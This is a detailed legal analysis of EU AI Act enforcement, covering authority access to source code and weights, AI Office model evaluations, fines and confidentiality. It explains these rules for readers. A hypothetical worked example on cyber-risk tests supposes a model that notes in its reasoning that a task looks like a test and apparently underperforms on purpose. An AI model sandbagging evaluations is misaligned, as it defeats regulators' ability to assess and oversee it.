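Suppose in January 2028 a company launches a tool that scores job applications, and a rejected applicant complains that it marks down people with career breaks. The tool is high-risk because hiring is an Annex III use. A national authority handles the case because the company uses its own small model, which is not a general-purpose model.

The authority first asks for the documentation, which states that the software deletes employment dates before scoring, so a career break should make no difference. It then asks for the data sets and finds that the training data consists of past decisions by employers, who interviewed 30% of applicants with unbroken careers and 18% of those with breaks. The model could have learned that pattern only if information about breaks reached it.

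Next, the inspectors open an account posing as an employer. They submit 1,000 pairs of invented CVs. Both CVs in a pair show the same total experience, but one has a two-year break. The CV with the break gets the lower score in 780 pairs. This does not prove a breach by itself; if it did, the authority could order a correction without needing the code. The Act requires the provider to look for biases in its data that could lead to discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them, but it does not ban biased results as such. The provider replies that it met this requirement by deleting the dates, and blames the result on settings that individual employers can change.

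The dispute is now about what happens to a CV between upload and score, which neither the data sets nor the documentation can settle. The authority therefore has a good case for reading the code. In its request, it should name the data-quality requirement, list the checks it has made and explain why they were not enough. Because Article 78 limits requests to what is strictly necessary, it should ask only for the parts that read CVs, prepare them for scoring and apply employers' settings.

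The provider might object that the authority should test more employer settings first. That objection is reasonable only if the provider will supply the settings. If the authority still demands the source code, the provider can ask a court to decide.

If the inspectors get access, they may find that the software deletes the dates only after it has calculated "months since last job" and passed that figure to the model, so the provider's safeguard does not work. The authority can then order the provider to fix it, and the inspectors will have read a few files without taking the whole product.

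If the inspectors instead find that no date information reaches the model, the cause is probably in what the model learned. It may be reacting to phrases such as "returning to work", which the inspectors couldn't tell from the code. The authority could ask the provider to run further experiments, but it probably couldn't demand the weights. No notified body will have seen them either, because providers of hiring tools assess their own systems.

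The case would change if the tool ran on another company's general-purpose model, because the provider might not be able to explain the model's behaviour. Under paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 75*, a national authority that cannot get information about the model despite all appropriate efforts can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. If the same company developed the model and sold the tool, the AI Office would normally handle the case from the start. A national authority that suspected a breach could ask the AI Office to act, and the office would have four months to say whether it would.

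### Before December 2027

Authorities cannot yet demand source code under these provisions, because the high-risk requirements do not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. The rules that classify systems as high-risk start on the same date, so until then Article 74(12) has no high-risk systems to apply to either.

Products already on the market by then will stay exempt for longer, until their design changes significantly. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt every later unit of the same type and model. A company that launched its CV tool in November 2027 could keep selling it, and no authority could demand its code under the Act while the design stayed the same. Software changes often, so the length of the exemption will depend largely on how big an update must be to count as significant.

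Authorities do have other powers in the meantime. Most of the Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent has applied since 2 December 2026. A national authority investigating such an app could rely on Regulation 2019/1020, and the AI Office could use its inspection and access powers on systems it supervises. This may make it easier to obtain the code of a banned app than that of a lawful hiring tool, because the exhaustion condition protects only high-risk systems. However, it is uncertain whether an app running on its provider's servers counts as "embedded software". Data-protection authorities can also demand the information they need from companies that process personal data, which includes most companies that handle CVs.

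## How the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model

The exhaustion condition that protects the source code of high-risk systems has no counterpart for general-purpose models. Once the AI Office has grounds to evaluate a model, it can ask for the code, the weights and much else. It can evaluate the most capable models without first asking the provider for information. Four articles, available in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, set out its powers: Article 91 on requests for information, Article 92 on evaluations, Article 93 on corrective measures and Article 101 on fines. The procedural regulation adds the detail.

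### Dialogue and requests for information

The AI Office usually begins informally. Since August 2025 it has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The European Commission's Q&A page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as a "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough.

Under the Act, the AI Office may, but need not, open a structured dialogue with a provider before it requests information, asks for access to a model or orders a measure. Before an access request, the dialogue covers the provider's internal testing, safeguards against systemic risk and other internal procedures. The Act doesn't expressly oblige a provider to attend, but Article 53 requires providers to cooperate with the Commission. The Future of Life Institute thinks it highly plausible that the Commission can fine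 a provider for breaching that duty.

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documents that the Act requires a provider to draw up, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A lawyer may reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading.

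The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) reports that they were headed "Simple request for information". The heading could mislead, because companies may ignore a simple request when the AI Office is supervising their AI systems. Article 91 has no equivalent and requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* also describes the requests as legally binding.

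### The two grounds for an evaluation

Before evaluating a model, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which consists of one representative from each member state. The Board gives an opinion but cannot block the evaluation. The AI Office must also have one of two grounds for evaluating the model.

The AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether the provider meets its obligations, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate those risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the scientific panel. The words "in particular" mean that the Office can also act without an alert. The Future of Life Institute notes that an alert needs a simple majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members, and that the Office then has two weeks to decide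 whether to use its powers.

The choice of ground matters for older models. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so until then the compliance ground is probably of little use against them. The systemic-risk ground does not depend on a breach, so the AI Office could arguably use it now.

Outside parties can prompt the AI Office to act. National authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers where they need help with their own tasks, under Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*. Companies that build a model into their own products can complain about its provider, and people who work with a provider can report it through a whistleblower tool. The AI Office still needs one of the grounds in Article 92 to evaluate a model. A customer's complaint about poor documentation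 would normally lead to a request for information first.

### What access can include

The Act provides for access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 2 of the European Commission's procedural regulation lists six kinds of access but does not define them, so the right-hand column below gives their most likely meanings.

| Access to | What it probably lets an evaluator do |
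| --- | --- |
| APIs | Send the model inputs and read its outputs, much as a paying customer does |
| Internal access | Use versions and tools that the provider reserves for its staff, such as a model without safety filters |
| Source code | Read the programs that train, run or test the model |
| Model weights | Run the model, or train it further to see which abilities emerge |
| Hosting infrastructure | Examine the servers, for example to see who can reach the weights |
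| Inspecting and modifying the system's state | Read the model's internal calculations as it produces an answer, and change them to see how the answer changes |

The kinds of access near the bottom of the table let evaluators learn things they can't learn through the API. For example, a model may refuse to help with an attack on a power grid because it lacks the knowledge or because it was trained to refuse. It is hard to tell which by sending prompts alone, but briefly retraining the model or altering its internal calculations gives evaluators a much better chance.

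The access the Commission requests may include, but is not limited to, "all levels of access granted to employees of ...". If a company let only a dozen engineers access the weights of its best model, the Commission could ask for the same rights as those engineers.

Evaluators could work with a model's weights on the provider's own servers instead of receiving a copy, and the regulation leaves that choice to the decision in each case. The Commission may also want the option of receiving copies. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German news site Heise, described plans for secure test environments in which the Commission could examine the most advanced models itself.

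The provider must keep any access the Commission requests free of "technical or other constraints" that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. Providers normally limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, and many use filters to block dangerous questions and suspend the accounts of people who keep asking them. An evaluator testing whether a model helps with nerve agents would trigger all of these measures. The words "or other" probably also cover contract terms, such as a clause allowing the provider to approve the results before the evaluator reports them.

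Slow access can also disrupt an evaluation, so the decision may set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much work it handles in a given time). The provider must grant access without undue delay and by the deadline, for which the regulation sets no minimum period. Under Article 13 of the regulation, a provider can request an extension before the deadline expires, but the Commission will consider whether it would harm the investigation.

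The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions in its logs would learn what the AI Office suspects and could train its next model to pass. But providers also rely on logs to detect theft. If weights leaked during an evaluation, a provider without logs would find it harder to prove where the leak began, and it needs that proof to claim damages from the EU.

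The phrase "to the extent necessary" allows a compromise. The provider could stop recording what evaluators type while still recording who connected and how much data left its servers. An independent third party could also hold sealed logs and open them only after a suspected leak. Neither arrangement is in the regulation, so a provider that wants one should propose it during the structured dialogue.

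Neither the Act nor the regulation limits how long an evaluation may last, and the AI Office is already considering long ones. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which independent outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. Its questions include whether such access should be continuous or periodic, and how to resolve disputes if evaluators want to widen their inquiry. The workshop concerns systemic risk assessment in general, but the answers could well influence how the AI Office uses Article 92.

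### Choosing and challenging the experts

The AI Office can test a model with its own staff, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as an adviser on testing. The Commission may also appoint independent experts. Article 4 of the procedural regulation allows it to publish a call for expressions of interest with selection criteria, build a standing list from the replies, and pick experts from that list without further selection. The article also allows it to appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire evaluators through public procurement.

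The standing list saves time, which matters when a new model may be obsolete within months. But the careful comparison of candidates could take place long before anyone knows which provider they will examine, so the Commission must check an expert's independence from that provider at the time of appointment.

A provider's right to object to an expert may come too late to help. The regulation refers to experts already "appointed" and does not require the Commission to name them in advance, reply to an objection by a set date or delay the evaluation while an objection is pending. A provider could first learn who the expert is on the day the expert starts work. The provision that lets the Commission dismiss an expert after an objection also mistakenly cites paragraph 4, on handling data, instead of paragraph 5, which contains the right to object, though a court would surely overlook this error.

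The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026) explains that the AI Office is separately developing a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the method in July. It concerns the outside evaluators whom providers themselves bring in to meet their duties on systemic risk, but it would be awkward for the Commission to appoint an evaluator that the AI Office had already scored poorly.

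### Compared with the rule for high-risk systems

| | High-risk system (Article 74(13)) | Model, compliance ground | Model, systemic-risk ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What officials must try first | Testing, auditing and checks on the provider's data and documentation | A request for information | Nothing |
| When they may go further | Those checks are exhausted or insufficient, and the code is necessary to assess the system | The information is insufficient | They are investigating a systemic risk at EU level |
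| Whom they must consult | Nobody | AI Board | AI Board |
| What they may see | Source code | Source code, weights and other access appropriate to the evaluation | The same |

Even the compliance ground is easier to satisfy than Article 74(13). If a reply is unsatisfactory, the AI Office may evaluate the model, and source code is one of the tools listed for that evaluation. The AI Office does not have to test the model through an API before asking for the code.

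The Act gives no reason for the difference, but two are plausible. First, a hiring tool's harms often show up in its data and outputs, while a large model may have worrying abilities that don't appear in ordinary use. Second, authorities in up to 27 countries might ask for a hiring tool's code, while only the AI Office would ask for a large model's. The first reason is fairly convincing. The second is weaker, because the number of people who see the code depends on how the AI Office staffs its evaluations.

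When a company builds a high-risk product on its own model and the AI Office supervises both, the office must meet the conditions in Article 74(13) to see the product's source code, but those conditions do not apply to the model's code. The code for both may be in the same repository. An evaluation under Article 92 concerns the "model", so the company could reasonably refuse to hand over the product's code as part of it. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus would support that refusal, because it rejects using general powers to get around specific limits.

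Unlike the rules for AI systems, Article 92 gives officials no right to enter premises, seal rooms or copy files from a laptop. The inspection powers that the Omnibus created cover only the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. To evaluate a model, the AI Office depends on the provider to grant access, and if the provider refuses, it can respond with a fine or a measure against the model.

### The limits that remain

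An access request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and the decision must specify the technical means, the components and the conditions. These details matter because EU courts have annulled Commission decisions for poor reasoning. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court of Justice struck down a long demand that a cement company provide information because the Commission had explained its suspicions too briefly and vaguely. A request for "all weights and code relating to safety" would risk annulment too.

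The access must also be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Evaluators would probably need a model's weights to test whether someone could remove its safeguards, but not to check whether the provider's copyright policy meets the Act's requirements. "Appropriate" is looser than "necessary", but Article 2 also limits the provider's duty to the elements "necessary to achieve" the purpose of the evaluation, and Article 78 limits requests for data to what is strictly necessary. The strict standard matters most when the Commission wants to take a copy. It fits less well when evaluators query a model on the provider's servers, because the provider then hands over little data.

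Article 94 of the Act also gives providers the right to respond before a decision, as companies can under general market-surveillance law (Springlex, *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*). How this right applies to an access decision is open to argument, since the Act applies that law's procedural rights only with the necessary adjustments.

A provider can challenge an access decision before the EU's General Court within two months. As with the AI Office's decisions on source code, it would need an interim order to withhold anything while the case is pending, and to get one it must show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The Commission would reply that its officials are bound by secrecy, so the harm is hypothetical. Judges sometimes compromise. In 2020 the General Court's president partly suspended a Commission demand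 for Facebook's internal documents until the parties had set up a virtual data room for documents containing sensitive personal data. A judge could similarly let evaluators use a model's weights but not remove them.

### Ordering changes and blocking a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. It can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", or request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply, so these requests are in effect orders.

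The Commission's power to order compliance doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If a provider tests its model badly but the model turns out to be safe, the Commission can fine it for breaching Article 55 but has no express power to order better tests. Oddly, the Commission must carry out an evaluation before requiring measures against a systemic risk, but Article 93 doesn't require one before a withdrawal, the harshest measure. A court would presumably expect strong evidence for a withdrawal anyway, since EU measures must be proportionate. If a provider has published its model's weights for anyone to download, a recall can't get the copies back.

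A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare compares this arrangement to settlements in EU competition law. Under the procedural regulation, the Commission can reopen a closed fining case if the provider breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, if the commitments prove ineffective, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

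Article 5 of the procedural regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures before it opens a fining case. It can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and if the Commission finds an apparent infringement on first examination. The article sets no maximum duration for these measures.

The power to order interim measures may not survive a court challenge, at least in its present form. The Commission made the regulation under two provisions of the Act, which authorise rules on how evaluations run and on procedure and safeguards in fining cases. Neither mentions interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the regulation only sets out a faster procedure. It is also unclear whether ignoring an interim measure can lead to a fine, because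 the fining rules refer to measures under Article 93, so a cautious Commission would cite that article as well when ordering one.

### Fines, time limits and daily penalties

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, does not comply with a measure the Commission has requested, or refuses access for an evaluation. Under Article 101, the maximum fine for any of these is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for failures to provide information or access, but this does not appear in Article 101.

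The €15 million figure matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The Act's rule for smaller firms, which applies the lower of the two amounts, covers fines under Article 99 but not fines on model providers. A start-up with turnover of €20 million could therefore in theory be fined three-quarters of its turnover. That is unlikely because fines must be proportionate, and the Commission must also consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

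Before fining a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reported a minimum of 14 days in the March draft. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a provider that appeals risks a larger one.

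The five-year limit on fines restarts with each investigative step, even an invitation to a structured dialogue. Suppose a provider sends an incomplete answer on 1 October 2026. The deadline for a fine is 1 October 2031, but if the AI Office requests access to the model on 1 June 2029, the deadline moves to 1 June 2034. However many steps the AI Office takes, the deadline cannot move past 1 October 2036, plus any time the case spends in court. Once a fining decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the money. Each attempt to collect restarts that period, with no overall limit.

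It is unclear whether the Commission can also impose periodic penalty payments, which accumulate each day until a provider complies. Article 101 lists the factors for setting "the fine or periodic penalty payment", and the procedural regulation sets time limits for such payments. But Article 101 authorises only fines, and no other provision gives the Commission power to impose periodic payments on model providers.

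The Omnibus makes the gap more obvious. Its new *Article 75c* expressly authorises daily penalties on companies whose AI systems the AI Office supervises, and lists the duties that these penalties may be used to enforce. The legislators added nothing similar for models. The Court of Justice held in *Könecke* (1984) that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis, and a passing reference in a list of factors hardly provides one. The Commission would probably lose in court if it tried to impose daily penalties on model providers.

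### A worked example: incomplete cyber-risk tests

Suppose a developer with annual turnover of €2 billion releases a model with systemic risk in February 2027. Its safety report describes 60 tests of whether the model can break into computer systems but gives results for only 40. The model succeeded in six of those 40.

In a structured dialogue, the developer explains that the other 20 tests were faulty. The AI Office then sends a request under Article 91 for the records of all 60 tests, the time allowed for each attempt and the reasons for discarding results. The developer supplies records for 52 tests and admits that it deleted the rest. The surviving records show that it stopped every attempt after 30 minutes, although a real attacker could let the model work all day.

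Some of the records contain working attack code, and the procedural regulation treats a document containing malware as never received. The Commission must tell the sender and allow time to fix the problem, but the developer would do better to agree beforehand on a safe way to send such files.

The AI Office now has a good case on the compliance ground, because the answers cannot show what the model would do with more time. It consults the Board and adopts a decision whose stated purpose is to check whether the developer tested the model with up-to-date methods, as Article 55 requires. The Office asks for API access without safety filters and enough capacity to run 50 attempts at once.

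The number of attempts that can run at once determines how long the evaluation takes. Ten attempts at each of 60 tests, at eight hours per attempt, take 4,800 hours in total. That is four days with 50 attempts running at once, or 100 days with two. A developer that allowed only two at once would be materially impeding the evaluation, even if it refused no requests.

The AI Office would also have reason to stop the developer from recording the content of the tests, especially new ones the experts write, but much less reason to stop it from recording who connected and when.

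Suppose the model now succeeds in 21 tests out of 60. In several failed attempts, the model writes in its reasoning that the task looks like a test, and the experts suspect that it performed below its real ability. To check, they want to read and alter its internal calculations. The original decision covered only API access, so the AI Office would need to amend it or adopt a new one. The experts can do this work on the developer's servers, so a demand for a copy of the weights would be hard to justify as strictly necessary.

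The AI Office could have skipped the April request and relied on the systemic-risk ground from the start.

The Commission would still have benefited from questioning the developer, because the experts used the answers to decide what to test, and those answers would help the Commission defend its decision in court.

If the results raise a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require safeguards, such as checks on who may use the model for security work. The developer might offer such safeguards itself, along with longer tests for future models, and the Commission could make the offer binding. The Commission could also fine the developer up to €60 million, for the poor testing or for negligently giving an incomplete answer.

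The developer might instead refuse to let anyone examine the model's internal calculations. The fine would again be capped at €60 million, and without daily penalties, a company earning far more than that from the model might decide to pay rather than comply. The Commission could then make the stronger threat of restricting the model's sale in the EU, but it would have to justify the restriction without the evidence the developer had withheld.

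## When confidential information may be passed on or disclosed

Article 78 allows officials to share a provider's information with other EU enforcers and some foreign regulators. In a fining case, a competitor's lawyers may read parts of it, and some of it can reach the public. The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 78, as the official text on EUR-Lex shows, but it amended other parts of the Act to create new ways to share information.

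### Between authorities in the EU

Under Article 78(4), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the confidentiality duty does not affect authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. An authority therefore cannot cite secrecy when another provision requires it to cooperate, but the paragraph gives it no new right to share information. The paragraph also preserves any duty to give information under national criminal law, so a prosecutor investigating a fatal accident could probably demand an inspector's notes.

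Article 75(3) lets a national authority ask the AI Office for information about the model behind a high-risk system. The AI Office must answer within 30 days, but it decides which information is relevant. For a hiring tool built on another company's model, it might send two pages of bias test results and withhold the rest of its file. In the European Commission's edition, the article also applies the mutual-assistance rules of Regulation 2019/1020. Those rules allow a refusal if the requesting authority has not shown that it needs the information, or if answering would substantially impair the work of the authority asked.

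Article 75(3), read literally, could cover model weights, which national authorities probably cannot demand themselves. The AI Office would have little reason to send the weights, because a national authority needs an explanation of the model's behaviour far more than a copy of the model.

The Omnibus added a second provision, Article 75a(7), for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. It allows the Office to appoint outside experts and auditors, or borrow staff from national authorities, and requires it to share the information obtained through this monitoring with the relevant national authorities. This duty applies if the Office hires an auditor to examine a chatbot, but not if its own staff do the same work. The drafters probably meant the auditor's findings, not the raw files, but the text uses the broader word "information". By contrast, under Article 75(2a), when a national authority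 has asked the AI Office to look into a suspected breach, the Office's progress reports must leave out anything confidential.

Article 75a(8) allows officials to use information collected under that article only for the purpose of the AI Act. The AI Office could not, for example, give a chatbot's code to the Commission's competition department as evidence for an antitrust case. The limit may be weaker in practice than it sounds. In *Asociación Española de Banca Privada* (1992), the Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use information from a Commission competition inquiry as evidence in their own cases, but could rely on it to decide whether to open an investigation. No equivalent clause covers information about general-purpose models, though a provider could argue for the same limit because a request for that information must state its purpose.

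Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can also obtain information. Since the Omnibus rewrote Article 77, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must give them what they need for their mandate and, if necessary, get it from the provider first. An equality body examining the hiring tool could ask for the authority's test results, and perhaps for the source code if the authority already has it. If the authority doesn't have the code, it would still have to meet the conditions in Article 74(13) to get it, since Article 77 doesn't mention source code.

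Police, border, immigration and asylum authorities have more control over their information than companies do. Article 78(3) applies when they use high-risk systems for biometrics, law enforcement or migration. If disclosure would jeopardise public and national security, an authority that received the information in confidence must first consult the authority that supplied it and the body that uses the system, but does not need their consent. Authorities may not exchange "sensitive operational data", which presumably includes the names on a watch list.

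When one of these bodies has developed the system itself, the technical documentation must stay on its premises. Inspectors can read it there or take a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may see the original or the copy. A private company has no comparable rights. No provision requires an authority to consult the company before passing its source code to another authority, or to tell the company afterwards.

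### Abroad

Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU when this is necessary and complies with international and trade agreements. The foreign regulator must also be party to a confidentiality arrangement "guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality". A government testing institute with no enforcement powers is arguably not a regulator, so Article 78(5) could exclude some of the bodies with the most expertise in evaluating large models.

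The Act does not define "adequate" or assign anyone to check it. Under the much stricter rules of EU data-protection law, the Commission must formally decide that a country protects personal data adequately before companies can rely on that finding, and the Court of Justice has struck down two such decisions on the United States. Under Article 78, each member state can judge adequacy for itself, so a provider's protection may depend on which government signed the arrangement.

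Competition law offers two models for these arrangements. Under the EU's 1991 agreement with the United States, authorities generally need a company's permission before they exchange its confidential information. The 2013 agreement with Switzerland lets authorities exchange evidence without it if both are investigating the same or related conduct. Article 78(5) does not mention the company's permission, so it allows either approach. For AI systems that the AI Office supervises, Article 75a(8) probably adds a limit, since a foreign regulator applying its own law would hardly be using the information for the purpose of the AI Act.

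### In a fining case

A company that faces a fine has a right of access to the file, meaning the evidence the European Commission has gathered. This access could expose the secrets of others whose documents are in the file, such as a customer that complained or a competitor that answered questions. In cases about general-purpose models, Articles 8 and 9 of the Commission's procedural regulation are meant to protect those secrets while still letting the accused provider defend itself.

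The provider can ask for access only after it receives the preliminary findings. Its own staff then get every document that the findings mention, with other people's secrets blacked out. The rest of the file, and the full versions of the blacked-out documents, go only to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named in advance. These advisers sign terms of disclosure that the Commission sets by decision. They may not tell the provider what they read, and may use it only for the case or for related proceedings under the AI Act. The Commission can send the documents electronically or require the advisers to read some or all of them at its offices.

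An adviser cannot be an employee of the provider when the Commission sets the terms. Until three years after the investigation, both the adviser and the provider must report any job the adviser takes with the provider or a competitor. The adviser must confirm that they no longer have access to the documents and will keep the contents secret, but nothing prevents them from taking the job. The regulation sets no penalty for an adviser who breaks the terms, although a lawyer would risk professional discipline, and the owner of the secret could sue.

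Advisers who need to discuss a document with their client have one week from receiving access to ask the Commission for a version the client can see, or for permission to bring in more advisers. The Commission grants such requests only exceptionally, where the access is "indispensable" to the right to be heard. It first asks the document's owner to agree, and decides the terms itself if the owner refuses. A week is little time to read a large file, and companies have objected to the restrictions on access.

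Even the advisers cannot see the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel or national authorities, or the correspondence between them. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can also withhold a document or black out parts of it if the likely harm to the company that supplied it outweighs the document's importance to the defence. However, the Commission may always disclose information it needs to prove an infringement.

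### How companies protect documents in the file

Companies that supply documents usually have to justify their own confidentiality claims. The Commission can require them to identify what is confidential, give reasons for each claim document by document, and provide a redacted version with a short description of each removed passage. If a company does not do this in time, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential, even if every page is marked "secret".

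If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it must tell the company, which has one week to object. The Commission may then adopt a reasoned decision setting a disclosure date at least one week after it notifies the company of the decision. In that time, the company can ask the General Court to suspend the decision. The Court of Justice held in *AKZO Chemie* (1986) that a company must have this opportunity before the Commission gives the company's documents to a complainant. In competition cases, an independent hearing officer rules on disputes over secrecy before they reach a court, but the procedural regulation doesn't provide for one.

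Article 9 covers documents obtained "for the purposes of proceedings" that the Commission has opened. Much of the evidence will date from earlier requests and evaluations. A court would probably apply the Article 9 safeguards to that evidence too, even though a literal reading might exclude it, because Article 8 gives access to the whole file and relies on Article 9 for the redactions.

### A worked example: a rival's memo in the file

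Suppose the Commission accuses a large developer of giving too little documentation to the companies that build products on its model. The file contains 400 documents, and the preliminary findings cite 60 of them. A start-up that makes note-taking software for hospitals filed the complaint and attached its error logs and emails with the developer, some of which name its customers. A rival developer supplied the documentation it gives its own customers, along with an internal memo on its training methods.

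The rival did this voluntarily. The Commission could not have compelled it to help, because Article 91 only allows the Commission to demand information from the provider of the model under investigation. But under Article 9 of the procedural regulation, anyone who supplies documents voluntarily is taken to agree that the Commission may give access to them under Article 8, so the rival should have left the memo out.

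The Commission asks both companies to mark their confidential information. The start-up blacks out its customers' names, describes them as "names of 14 hospitals" and explains that the developer sells a competing product. It also wants to hide the error rates in its logs, but the Commission refuses because the developer can't answer the accusation without seeing them. The start-up objects within the week, and the Commission adopts a decision. The start-up then has as little as seven days to find a lawyer and get a court to intervene.

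If it does not go to court, access looks like this:

| Document | The developer's staff | Its named outside advisers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start-up's emails, cited in the findings | Yes, without the hospitals' names | In full |
| Start-up's error logs, cited in the findings | Yes, including the error rates | In full |
| Rival's training memo, not cited | No | In full, unless the Commission withholds it |
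| AI Office's emails with national authorities | No | No |

The rival could ask the Commission to withhold the memo even from the advisers. The rival has a good argument, because the memo is very sensitive and the accusation doesn't depend on it. If the Commission refuses, the developer's technical expert will read the memo and could join another AI company a year after the case ends. The expert would have to report the new job and promise to keep the contents secret, but nobody could check whether the memo influenced the expert's work there.

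The start-up gets no access to the file. If the Commission plans to drop the case, it must first let the start-up comment, because the case began with the start-up's complaint. The Commission would have to explain its reasons without revealing the developer's secrets, so the start-up may find it hard to comment usefully.

### The October 2026 draft for AI systems

These rules do not cover cases about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot built on its developer's own model. In those cases, the Omnibus gives companies access to the file through "negotiated disclosure", in which the parties try to agree on terms and the AI Office decides if they cannot. The Omnibus also lets the Commission regulate the details.

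The Commission published a draft of those details on 12 October 2026 and invited comments until 9 November. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes nine articles that cover access to the file, business secrets and time limits for fines. The time limit on imposing fines would work as it does for model providers, and six kinds of investigative step would restart it. The draft carried a notice that it contained only the preliminary views of Commission staff, who planned to have it adopted by the end of the year.

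According to Rijo, companies would see the file only through outside advisers. If that means their own staff would not receive even redacted documents, the draft is stricter than the procedural regulation. A company under investigation for both its model and its chatbot would then face different access rules for two files that might contain many of the same documents.

The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the safeguards for access to the file, but recommended stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. This seems right, because they have the most to lose. A small company that depends on a developer's model may fear losing access if it complains, and an employee who reports their employer may fear dismissal. Removing a name may not be enough to protect a source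 if only three people could have written the document, as the case of Stanley Adams showed.

### Requests from the public

Regulation 1049/2001 gives any EU citizen, and any person or company based in the EU, a right to ask for documents that the Commission holds. Applicants don't have to give a reason, so a competitor can apply. The Commission must normally reply within 15 working days and can extend this by another 15. In *AI Act presentation* (2025), a request published on the website AsktheEU, the Commission needed the extension to consult other departments. The applicant received AI Office slides made for a European Parliament working group.

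A request for source code or weights will probably fail. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine commercial interests, including intellectual property, or the purpose of investigations, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, regardless of any public interest in disclosure. Tests showing how to get a model to help with a cyberattack could fall under both exceptions. If the exceptions cover only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

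In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), a cartel case, the Court of Justice let the Commission presume that releasing documents from an investigation file would cause harm, without examining each one. The Court relied partly on the strict rules about who may see such files. The AI Act's procedural regulation contains similar rules, so the presumption would probably apply to fining cases under the Act.

The position is less clear for reports that providers file routinely, outside any investigation, and no court has decided whether a presumption of secrecy covers them. In *PTC Therapeutics* (2020), the Court allowed the EU's medicines agency to release a drug company's clinical study report because the company had not explained specifically how disclosure would harm it. A model's safety report is a similar kind of document. However, the Act expressly applies Article 78 to documents that model providers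 submit under Articles 53 and 55, which would help the Commission argue for a presumption of secrecy for these documents too.

The Court held in *Baumeister* (2018), a case about a financial supervisor's files, that information at least five years old is normally no longer secret unless the company shows that it is still essential to its commercial position. Few AI developers will depend on a five-year-old training recipe, but a data set might stay valuable for longer. National authorities apply their own countries' laws on access to documents, so the same document may be easier to obtain from one authority than from another.

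### What the authorities publish themselves

When the AI Office finds a breach or accepts binding commitments concerning an AI system it supervises, it must publish its decision. It must name the parties and give the decision's main content and any penalty, while taking account of the parties' interest in protecting confidential information. The Act does not require the same for fines on model providers. The Commission will probably publish those decisions anyway, since the procedural regulation lets it set a deadline for companies to identify secrets in a decision.

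Authorities can publish information long before they reach a decision. Article 78(4) preserves their power to issue warnings, and Regulation 2019/1020 requires market surveillance authorities to publish information that they consider relevant to protecting users. An authority that found a dangerous fault in a medical device could therefore warn hospitals before its investigation ended, but it would rarely need to publish the faulty code.

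So far the AI Office has been discreet about its investigations. Mondaq reports that the Office sent two groups of requests in August 2026: one to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content, and one about safety and security, whose recipients the Commission has not publicly identified.

### Whistleblowers and the press

Article 78 protects trade secrets "except in the cases referred to in Article 5" of the EU Trade Secrets Directive. That article requires courts to dismiss a trade-secret claim in four situations:

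1. The person was exercising the right to freedom of expression and information, including media freedom.
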